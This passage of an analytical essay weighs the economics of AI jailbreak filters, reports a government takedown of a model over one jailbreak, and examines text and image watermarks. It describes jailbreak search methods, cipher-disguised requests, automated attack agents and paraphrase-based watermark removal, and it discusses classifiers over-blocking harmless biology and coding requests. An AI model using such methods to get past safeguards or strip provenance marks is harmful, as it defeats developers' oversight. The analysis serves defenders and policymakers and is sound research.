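Sharing therefore removes most of the protection, and a fast patch restores it. In practice, sharing does even more damage than the table shows, because people who copy a jailbreak from a forum don't pay any of the $5,000, and whoever found it may have done so for fun or a reputation. The people who copy it pay only $25 per use until the patch arrives. A patch helps only if the next jailbreak is about as expensive to find as the last one. If attackers can get around the patch by rewording the old attack, $F$ may drop from $5,000 to $100, and the attack is profitable from its first use.

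In this model, a filter can deter a swindler, who has many other ways to earn $150. But if someone planning a massacre would pay $1 million for the right answers, having to spend $5,000 to find a jailbreak won't deter them, even if they can use it only once. Constitutional Classifiers are aimed at this second kind of attacker. A filter works against such a person only if they lack the skill to find a jailbreak, can't get one from somebody else, or are likely to be caught while trying.

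### What does it cost to find a jailbreak?

AISI measures this effort in hours of expert work. The time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose 40-fold, from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, between two models released six months apart. An already public attack worked on the first model, but the second required a new one. If an expert's time costs $200 an hour, $F$ rose from about $33 to $1,400. In the swindler's example, the first jailbreak pays for itself immediately and the second only after 12 uses. AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts did.

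The improvement is narrow, though. In *State of Jailbreaks*, which describes the same team's work, Davies (2025) calls the time needed for a jailbreak a rough measure. The team took about 5 hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse but only 10 minutes on other harmful topics. Across recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. Both accounts attribute the gains mainly to how much effort a company puts into its safeguards. In a public attack contest, differences in general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

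More recent figures do not show a further rise. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Six hours for hacking and seven for biology aren't directly comparable, and the attackers had also improved. Davies says his team developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders made progress, so a filter has to improve just to keep the time needed to break it constant.

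Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, said that testers at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI safeguards, had found universal jailbreaks with a 100% success rate for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 "within a week or two" of starting. He also said that the new safeguards make attacks meaningfully harder in the few areas they cover. These statements are compatible because a week of work by specialists is a real burden for a swindler but a small one for a government or a well-funded terrorist group.

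In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as biology or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes the search software, which breaks known jailbreaks into building blocks and recombines them at random. For Grok 4.5, the cost was $24 in the weakest area and $58 for an attack that worked in every area. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would have to spend over $14,000 to find one this way, if one exists.

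Those prices are for an attacker who puts little thought into the search. The testers also tried 500 expert-guided combinations for the full technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and for some models this expertise multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten. The $14,000 figure is a lower bound for random search, and a skilled attacker might find a jailbreak for less. FAR.AI also held back some known attacks. Still, a gap of more than a hundredfold under identical conditions is good evidence that filters and training can raise attackers' costs.

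Whether this protects the public depends on the other models available. An attacker whom Fable 5 refuses can try Grok, so the relevant $F$ is the lowest price among all the models able to do the job. A strong filter therefore protects only the abilities that more weakly guarded models lack. Building a model with any given ability gets cheaper over time, so eventually somebody will offer that ability without good safeguards. Until then, the filter gives defenders time to prepare, a delay that AISI calls an "adaptation buffer". For example, a health agency could use the same ability to improve its detection of outbreaks.

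### What is left of the model's ability?

A jailbreak can also reduce $V$ by making the chatbot's answers worse. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this loss by training models to refuse harmless questions with easily graded answers, such as math problems, and then getting around the refusals with eight jailbreaks. Some of the jailbreaks lowered accuracy by up to 92%.

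A loss that large would be excellent protection, because it stays the same when attackers share a jailbreak. In the swindler's example, a 92% loss would cut the value of a $200 answer to $16. Each use still costs $25, so the attack would lose money even if the jailbreak were free and never patched.

But the loss shrinks as models improve. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers, on five sets of biology and science questions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to reason for as long as possible. This is partly because many of the jailbreaks hide the question in a cipher, which a stronger model decodes more easily. AISI's automated technique leaves the question unchanged and reduced Opus 4.6's performance by only 2%. Some elaborate ciphers also got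 past the classifier more than half the time, but they reduced the model's performance by about a third.

Small losses add up over a long project. Suppose an attacker needs 20 correct answers in a row and can't detect a mistake. With a 2% loss on each answer, the chance of getting all 20 right falls by about a third compared with an unprotected model. With a 7.7% loss it falls by a factor of 5, and with a 33.1% loss by a factor of about 3,000. Sharma and colleagues used similar reasoning to argue that their prototype could make a project with many steps far less likely to succeed. The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, and an attacker could avoid many of them by asking each question several times and comparing the answers.

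There is little evidence on harder tasks. In a preliminary experiment with Opus 4.6 working as an agent, some of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. The main experiments used multiple-choice questions on harmless biology and covered only Anthropic's models. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past the company's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks reducing a model's abilities when arguing that the model is safe. That advice is hard to dispute, because the strongest attack they tested caused almost no loss.

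### Is a day of computing real security?

By the standards of cryptography, none of these filters takes enough effort to beat to count as secure. A common encryption key has 128 bits, which allows about $3.4\times10^{38}$ possibilities. A machine trying a billion billion keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. A cryptographer would call a filter broken if an attacker can find a universal jailbreak with a day of rented computing or a day of an expert's time. On this view, the difference between 10 minutes and 7 hours is unimportant because any serious attacker can spend 7 hours.

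A filter that takes attackers a day to beat is still worth having if the developer notices the attack and responds within that day. Safes work the same way. Testing laboratories rate them by how many minutes they resist a skilled burglar with power tools, and a bank buys a 30-minute safe because it expects the alarm to bring the police within 30 minutes.

This argument is weaker for chatbots because information, unlike stolen money, can't be recovered once an attacker has read it. Someone with a universal jailbreak might ask all their questions in one afternoon, and a patch the next morning would stop only the people who come later. Fast patching therefore works well against fraud, where the harm grows with every use, but much less well against a catastrophe that requires only one successful attacker. To prevent such a catastrophe, the developer has to detect the search for a jailbreak before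 it succeeds.

### When AI systems look for the breaks

So far, $F$ has mostly been the cost of expert time, which AI systems may greatly reduce. Nasr and colleagues observe that in ordinary computer security, people still come up with most new attacks and use software mainly as an aid. Image defenses were an exception, since simple algorithms that needed little computation broke them far more reliably than people could. More recently, researchers have automated the work of designing and programming the attack.

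*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break published defenses. The model receives a paper on an image defense, along with the defense's code, and has to write a program that produces adversarial examples. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of published defenses and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. It measures a research skill directly, since researchers in the field publish papers on breaking such defenses.

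In March 2025, the best agent broke 21% of the published defenses. A later version of *AutoAdvExBench* from the same year reports 30% for Claude Opus 4 alone and 37% for several agents combined. The agents together broke 87% of the simplified defenses, which use the same ideas as published ones, so much of the remaining difficulty was in coping with messy research code. Language models have become much better at programming since then, so current models would probably score higher. Some of the defenses already had published breaks that the models might have seen in training, but giving an agent the paper that described the break didn't help it much.

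AI agents can also improve the attack algorithms themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), researchers gave coding agents a library of more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models and let them write and test new ones. The agents' methods outperformed every existing one. Against an open safety classifier from OpenAI, the best succeeded on up to 80% of requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. The researchers don't consider this a step change in jailbreaking, because the new methods need access to the model's gradients. That requirement protects a filter that runs only on its developer's computers, but a company that relies on a downloadable filter gives attackers an exact copy to practice on.

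In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, Franco (2026) used software to make hundreds of thousands of attempts to jailbreak Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with 7,826 different harmful requests. Both models resisted most attacks, and disguising requests in a fixed way almost never worked. Most of the successes came from attacks that kept adapting to the model's replies. Franco concludes that even the best models "remain reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". This is consistent with FAR.AI's result for Fable 5, because an attacker can succeed on many individual requests, each with its own wording, without finding one technique that works on most of them.

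Cheap automated search would undo much of what patching achieves. Suppose an AI system cuts the swindler's cost of finding a jailbreak from $5,000 to $50. Even if the developer patches every jailbreak after a single use, the swindler pays $50 + $25 = $75 for something worth $150, and can then search again.

The developer would then have to make the search itself expensive. An automated search usually sends many requests that the filter blocks, and Anthropic has suggested watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers. If a search is blocked 10,000 times and the developer closes each account after 50 blocks, the attacker needs 200 accounts. At $20 each, they cost $4,000, which brings $F$ most of the way back to where it was. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a filter's value will increasingly depend on what the developer does after it blocks a request. A strict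 limit would also shut out some honest users, such as biologists whose ordinary work keeps triggering the filter.

Developers can run the same searches before attackers do. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers partly on attacks generated by a language model, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest doing more of this to improve the next version. Developers have the advantage of searching with full access to the model and without being blocked, but an attacker needs only one weakness that they missed.

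## What standard should a deployed filter be held to?

In June 2026, the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline because of one reported jailbreak. A month later, FAR.AI searched for a universal jailbreak of the same model and found none. The dispute was over whether a filter must stop every jailbreak and, if not, how serious a jailbreak must be before a company should withdraw its product.

### The June shutdown

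Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with safety classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests. Participants in a bounty program had spent over 1,000 hours attacking it without finding a universal jailbreak.

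Amazon researchers then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report, and on the evening of Friday, June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the letter ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

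Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks Commerce probably used its power to impose an export license requirement on a single company without notice. Commerce had used this power to block chip sales to China, but the government had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. It is far from clear that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Rozenshtein argues that Commerce would therefore have to defend a ban on all foreign access as a precaution, needed because Anthropic's filters were inadequate. The legal dispute therefore depended on the technical question of whether the filters were adequate.

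David Sacks, a White House adviser, has given most of the government's side. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to withdraw Fable. Sacks considers a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon serious almost by definition.

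The news outlet Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that Amazon had alerted the government and that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak. Amazon said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks.

Anthropic called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It later reported that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, read the Amazon findings and agreed. She wrote, "It's not a jailbreak" (Ma, 2026), and considered the prompts ordinary defensive work.

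Anthropic had a lot of money at stake, and Moussouris saw the findings because Anthropic showed them to her. Still, the government and Amazon could easily have checked the comparison with weaker models, since most of those models were public. It is harder to determine what else the technique could do. The vulnerabilities in the report are only samples of its output, and they gave an attacker nothing new because weaker models could find them too. Someone would have to try the technique on harder targets to learn whether it also unlocks abilities that only Mythos has. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities but doesn't describe how it checked.

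### A fix for one technique

Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government had treated the old safeguards as inadequate. But according to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

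Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* criticizes the fix for targeting one known technique, doing nothing about undiscovered ones, and leaving Fable 5's abilities in place. The first two criticisms are correct. The 99% figure comes from a single old attack, and such results have predicted very little about how defenses perform against new attacks. The third criticism applies to any filter, and removing the abilities would also take them away from the people who fix software.

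The fix may also have done very little even against the known technique. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system sends it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, an attacker could still get much the same help.

### The safety margin

A filter for hacking requests has to deal with work that both attackers and defenders do. Anthropic sorts such requests into four categories.

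| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow, apart from false alarms |

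The classifiers also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, truly dangerous ones score at least 0.8, and the developer blocks everything above 0.5. If a jailbreak disguises requests and lowers their scores by 0.2, a truly dangerous request still scores at least 0.6, so the classifier blocks it. The same disguise lowers the score of a search for a simple vulnerability from 0.6 to 0.4, so that request gets through. The user has bypassed the classifier, but only for a request that the developer was blocking as a precaution.

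Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one specific dangerous behavior, and universal jailbreaks are more serious. People had publicly claimed other jailbreaks of Fable 5 within days of its release, and as of June 30 Anthropic considered all those reported minor. By that account, Amazon's finding did not disprove the main claim made for the filter, that it would stop uniquely dangerous behavior. But users who thought that none of the filter's blocks could be bypassed would have been wrong.

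The margin is somewhat like the radius in randomized smoothing, except that nobody has proved how far a clever prompt can lower a score. A wider margin makes a successful attack less likely but doesn't rule it out.

A wider margin also blocks more honest users. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous. A narrow margin misses 10 of them and blocks 1% of the harmless requests, or about 10,000. A wider margin misses only one but blocks 5% of the harmless requests, or about 50,000. For each additional dangerous request it stops, the wider margin blocks more than 4,000 additional harmless ones. That may be justified if the dangerous request could help someone shut down a hospital, but it isn't if a weaker model would have answered anyway.

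Anthropic made the margin for hacking larger than in any earlier release, and the margin for biology larger still. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because refining the filter first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. A user who asked about a lab result might therefore get an answer from a weaker model.

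On August 7, Anthropic loosened the filter. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the new version sent about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through, but those about virology, toxicology and molecular design are still blocked.

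The 85% measures how much less the filter blocks, and a developer could achieve that reduction just by narrowing the margin. Anthropic reports checking that the new classifier still generally catches harmful content, and better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. But judging the change would also require knowing the share of dangerous requests that each version misses under adaptive attack.

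Professional biologists gained little from the update. For them, Anthropic is relying on access programs that verify their identity and then apply looser filters. These programs could considerably reduce the burden of the margin, since a request is much less worrying from a known vaccine laboratory than from an anonymous account. They also give attackers a reason to steal or fake a biologist's credentials.

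Outside evaluators have begun to measure both whether models refuse harmful requests and whether they answer harmless ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026) introduced an index that scores both, combining four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals withstand common jailbreak techniques.

### Is perfect resistance a reasonable demand?

Anthropic protested in June that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but independent evidence supports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways around the safeguards of leading models.

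Two newer models would still fail a test that allowed no failures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with chemical weapons. In November 2026 tests, the rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries against the first model and 12 against the second.

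Anthropic says that full robustness is "probably impossible" for any AI model. A developer can achieve it by blocking everything, and Fable 5's original biology filter came fairly close to that, but nobody has built a filter that resists every attack and still allows useful work on related topics. In practice, requiring a perfect filter means requiring the developer to withhold the capability from the public.

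For some abilities, that may be the right demand. Anthropic itself judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere. For that kind of danger, the difficulty of building a better filter is not a reason to release the model. The demand makes little sense for finding vulnerabilities that half a dozen public models can also find.

A rule that any jailbreak can trigger a shutdown also discourages people from looking for jailbreaks and reporting them. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in June that AI companies might become less willing to discuss vulnerabilities with the government and keep more models to themselves, according to Ma. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, and a report by Amazon's researchers led to Anthropic's best product being taken off the market for 18 days. Another investor might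 hesitate to report a similar finding.

In July, FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* proposed a less demanding test, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which consists entirely of defenses that other leading developers already use. No company can call such a standard impossible, and the cost of jailbreaking varies widely between models, which suggests that some companies fall well short of it. But these defenses may not be enough for the most dangerous abilities. For those, a better test would be the measured cost of breaking the filter, provided that the testers adapt their attacks and the required cost rises with the harm a jailbreak could do.

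### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

If some jailbreaks are tolerable, companies and governments need a way to tell which ones are not. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking-related jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale uses four scores to place a jailbreak at one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

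| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many types of attack |
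| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the known technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The evaluator adds up the scores to get a provisional level. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Otherwise, the evaluator may raise the provisional level but never lower it. The evaluator might raise it because the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a critical flaw in widely used software, because the developer has no quick fix, or because an attacker could combine the jailbreak with other known weaknesses.

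Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in very widely used logging software, which was made public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and it had found the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. The jailbreak would have scored zero for breadth if it worked only on this one flaw, but an evaluator could still have raised the level because so many systems were exposed.

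If someone jailbreaks a model today and it finds the same flaw, the jailbreak is CJS-0. Every security scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The model did the same thing in both cases, but attackers now have other ways to find the flaw.

On Anthropic's account of what happened in June, Amazon's finding would also be CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same. On Sacks's account, the jailbreak gave access to a cyberweapon and would rank much higher. With the scale, both sides would have known to test whether the technique unlocked anything that other tools couldn't do, though the scale itself would not have settled the argument.

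The zero rule has a weakness because capability gain is relative to what is publicly available, including other companies' models. If one company releases an equally capable model with poor safeguards, jailbreaks of everyone else's models drop toward CJS-0. That is reasonable for a single incident, since the attacker could use the other model instead. But if every company judges its own jailbreaks this way, each can cite the others' weak safeguards, and none has a reason to fix the problem first.

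A different scale shows how much depends on the choice of criteria. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bounty program for AI vulnerabilities, uses

$$\text{JEF}=10\times(0.25\,BV+0.15\,BM+0.3\,RT+0.3\,FD),$$

where $BV$ and $BM$ are the shares of tested vendors and models that the jailbreak affects, $RT$ reflects how many subjects it works on, and $FD$ how dangerous its output is. Take a jailbreak that works on one of five vendors and one of ten models, with $RT=0.2$ and the maximum $FD$ of 1. It scores $10\times(0.05+0.015+0.06+0.3)$, or about 4.3 out of 10. If that one model can find critical flaws that nothing else can, CJS would treat the jailbreak as far more serious than this middling score suggests. The 0DIN score is better suited to spotting a technique that many companies need to fix at once.

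Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares CJS with scales that security teams already use. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates how severe a software flaw is. Security specialists later added separate systems for estimating how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw and for deciding how urgently to fix it, because severity alone was not enough for either. CJS combines severity and ease of attack in one number, so two jailbreaks at the same level might need different responses.

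### Who should do the grading?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the CJS scale but object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own models. Developers like to announce that their models withstood outside testing, which gives them a reason to understate what testers find. The two propose that companies publish their grading rules and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. Later, a separate organization would receive reports, grade them and notify every affected company. Software security has had such a body since 1988. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, says companies dispute the severity of even his organization's findings.

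Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), calls for the US standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defense, intelligence and health agencies to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards required at each. It compares this to biosafety levels for laboratories. These agencies have expertise that a company may lack, such as judging whether an answer would really help someone build a weapon. Independent examiners inside the companies would check compliance.

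But the June shutdown also shows the risk of letting officials decide without clear rules. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) points out that Commerce did not publish its order or explain why it singled out Anthropic. The Pentagon was already in a dispute with the company, so people suspected a political motive. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block dangerous models, with protections against arbitrary decisions.

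The case for outside grading is strongest for capability gain, because that score can end the whole assessment. Measuring it properly requires access to the model without its filters and experts who can compare the model's work with existing tools. A developer has that access and usually some of those experts, but it also benefits most from a score of zero. Government testers or an independent laboratory could make the same comparison if companies gave them access. Publishing the rules in advance would make it harder for either side to change the standard after an incident.

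The industry has moved some way toward a common scale for rating jailbreaks. In *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, Ferreira (2026) reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modeled on CVSS. The forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, much like Anthropic's draft. The proposal has wider support than one from a single company, but the companies would still be writing their own rules.

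The government has been less open. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), but *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House is not releasing it. Outside researchers who find a jailbreak therefore still can't look up whether it is the kind that could lead to a model being taken offline.

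## Is a watermark worth deploying if it can be removed?

The European Union has published detailed expectations for watermarks, another imperfect defense. Since August 2, 2026, companies that offer generative AI in the EU have had to mark the text, images, sound and video their systems produce, so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. Anthropic now marks the text Claude writes, and acknowledges that a complete rewrite removes the mark. Whether such a mark is still worth having depends on who has a reason to remove it and whether an attacker can add it to something the AI didn't produce.

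### The green list

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced a scheme that much later work attacks or builds on. A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and software then draws one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely to be chosen. Before each draw, the watermarking software seeds a random number generator with the previous token and uses it to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then adds a constant $\delta$ to the score of every green token.

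Suppose two words fit equally well, one green and one red. With $\delta=2$, the chance of the green word rises from 50% to 88%. But after "Barack", the model may give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if "Obama" is red, its probability only falls to about 99.6%. The text still makes sense, but that word adds nothing to the watermark, which depends on places where several words are plausible.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary, someone who writes $T$ tokens without knowing the lists will use about $\gamma T$ green ones. The test measures how many standard deviations the actual count $G$ lies above that number:

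$$z=\frac{G-\gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

In a text of $T=200$ tokens, with a fraction $\gamma=0.5$ of the vocabulary marked green, unwatermarked writing has about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 7.07. A text with 130 green tokens has $z=30/7.07$, or about 4.2. The detector flags it because Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unwatermarked text should exceed only about 3 times in 100,000. If someone paraphrases the text and the count drops to 112, $z$ falls to about 1.7 and the detector no longer flags it.

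A lower threshold would let the detector catch the paraphrase, but it would also flag more innocent people. Among 100,000 essays that students wrote themselves, a threshold of 4 wrongly flags about 3, and a threshold of 1.7 flags about 4,500. The real numbers may be higher, because *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that the $z$ formula is an approximation that underestimates false positives. Human-written text that keeps repeating a phrase can also trigger the detector, unless the detector counts each repeated phrase only once.

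Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 passages of roughly 200 tokens with a small open model. The passages averaged about 160 green tokens each, and the detector caught 98.4% of the passages without flagging any human text. Most of the misses were passages that gave the model few choices, such as near-copies of text it had memorized.

### Changing only the source of randomness

Green lists change the odds of each word, which can make the writing slightly worse. In 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working with OpenAI, proposed a way to avoid this. Schemes based on his proposal keep the model's odds but replace the random number used to pick each word with one computed from a secret key and the preceding few words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference,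 but someone who knows pi can later recognize the sequence of moves.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, as a tournament between candidate tokens. In the simplest tournament, the software draws two candidates from the model's usual probabilities. The watermarking key and the four preceding tokens determine a score of 0 or 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The candidate with the higher score wins, and ties are broken at random.

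Suppose "overcast" and "gray" each have a probability of 50%. If "overcast" scores 1 and "gray" scores 0, "gray" wins only when both candidates are "gray", so "overcast" appears 75% of the time. After different preceding words, the scores may be reversed, in which case "overcast" appears 25% of the time, or equal, in which case it appears 50% of the time. Averaged over all possible scores, "overcast" still has a 50% chance.

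The winning token's score averages 0.625, compared with 0.5 for a token in text written without the key. Over 200 choices, the scores total about 125 instead of 100, and someone with the key can detect the difference. Dathathri and colleagues usually ran 30 rounds per token, with separate scores for each round, which gives the detector more evidence.

To test whether users noticed the watermark, Google compared about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot, some with the watermark and some without. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, well within chance, and Google adopted the watermark for Gemini. This is good evidence that watermarking needn't make a product worse. The comparison didn't test resistance to attackers, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrasing weakens the watermark and that people may be able to forge it.

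### How much editing removes a text watermark?

The paraphrase could have lowered the green count from 130 to 112 while leaving most tokens unchanged. In the basic green-list scheme, a token's color depends on that token and the one before it. If an attacker replaces a share $c$ of the tokens at random, the original color survives at about $(1-c)^2$ of the positions. The surplus of 30 green tokens then shrinks to $30(1-c)^2$, which reaches 12 when $c$ is about 37%.

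A scheme that looks at four preceding tokens is easier to disrupt, because each replacement affects five positions. The surviving share is $(1-c)^5$, and replacing 17% of the tokens does the same damage. A short window therefore makes the mark more robust, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes, but it also makes the secret lists easier to learn. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' formula implies that learning every list by brute force takes 2.5 billion tokens for a window of one and about $3\times10^{23}$ for a window of four.

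Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. If a rewrite always leaves 56% of the tokens green, as in the example, $z$ rises back above 4 at around 1,100 tokens. A student who lightly paraphrases a long essay could still be caught.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues attacked their own watermark by using a smaller language model to replace words in the marked text. Replacing 10% of the words hardly affected detection, while replacing 30% removed the mark much more often but roughly tripled the text's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is according to a language model. They assumed that the attacker's other models were much weaker than the watermarked one, since anyone with an equally good unmarked model could use that instead. They also excluded paraphrasing by hand from their threat model.

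Later attackers did much better with small models. According to *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026), Diaa and colleagues trained openly available paraphrasing models to evade known watermarks. The models evaded every watermark tested, including ones not used in their training, with negligible loss of quality and without querying a detector.

In *Vaporizer* (2026), the best of several attacks on SynthID-Text may have made many more samples undetectable in practice than its 14% success rate suggests. The attack, which used an older paraphrasing model, counted as a success only if the text's score fell below 0.5. If this is the average score described above, unmarked text also centers on 0.5, so about half of all human writing would score too high to count as a success.

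### Removing marks from images

Image watermarks have a similar record. In "Erasing the Invisible," a 2024 contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, participants tried to remove watermarks from pictures. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) reports that attackers who knew the watermarking method, but not its key, removed marks more effectively than attackers who knew neither. Knowledge of the defense also mattered a great deal in attacks on image classifiers.

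The same paper describes a very easy attack, which is to add a second watermark to the picture. Adding and removing a watermark are nearly the same problem, since both involve finding an invisible change that alters a detector's output. Software for adding one watermark can therefore destroy another, so every company that releases watermarking software also gives attackers a tool for removing watermarks.

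*MarkNull* (August 2026) reported attacks on SynthID-Image, the watermark Google uses on its generated pictures. The researchers made 20 pictures with Google's Imagen 3, attacked them, and asked Gemini to check for the mark. The watermark withstood one simpler attack but suffered what they call "a catastrophic failure" against more advanced ones. Twenty pictures are too few for a precise success rate, and Gemini's results may differ from those of Google's internal detector. The test still matters because the watermark is in commercial use.

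### Can any watermark resist removal?

In *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023), Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argue that better designs won't solve the problem of removal. They call a watermark "strong" if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the content significantly worse. A "weak" watermark only has to withstand specified changes, such as a limited number of edits. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions.

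One assumption is that the attacker can judge whether a changed version is still as good as the original. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes that at least sometimes preserve quality, and that enough of these changes can turn any good answer into any other good answer.

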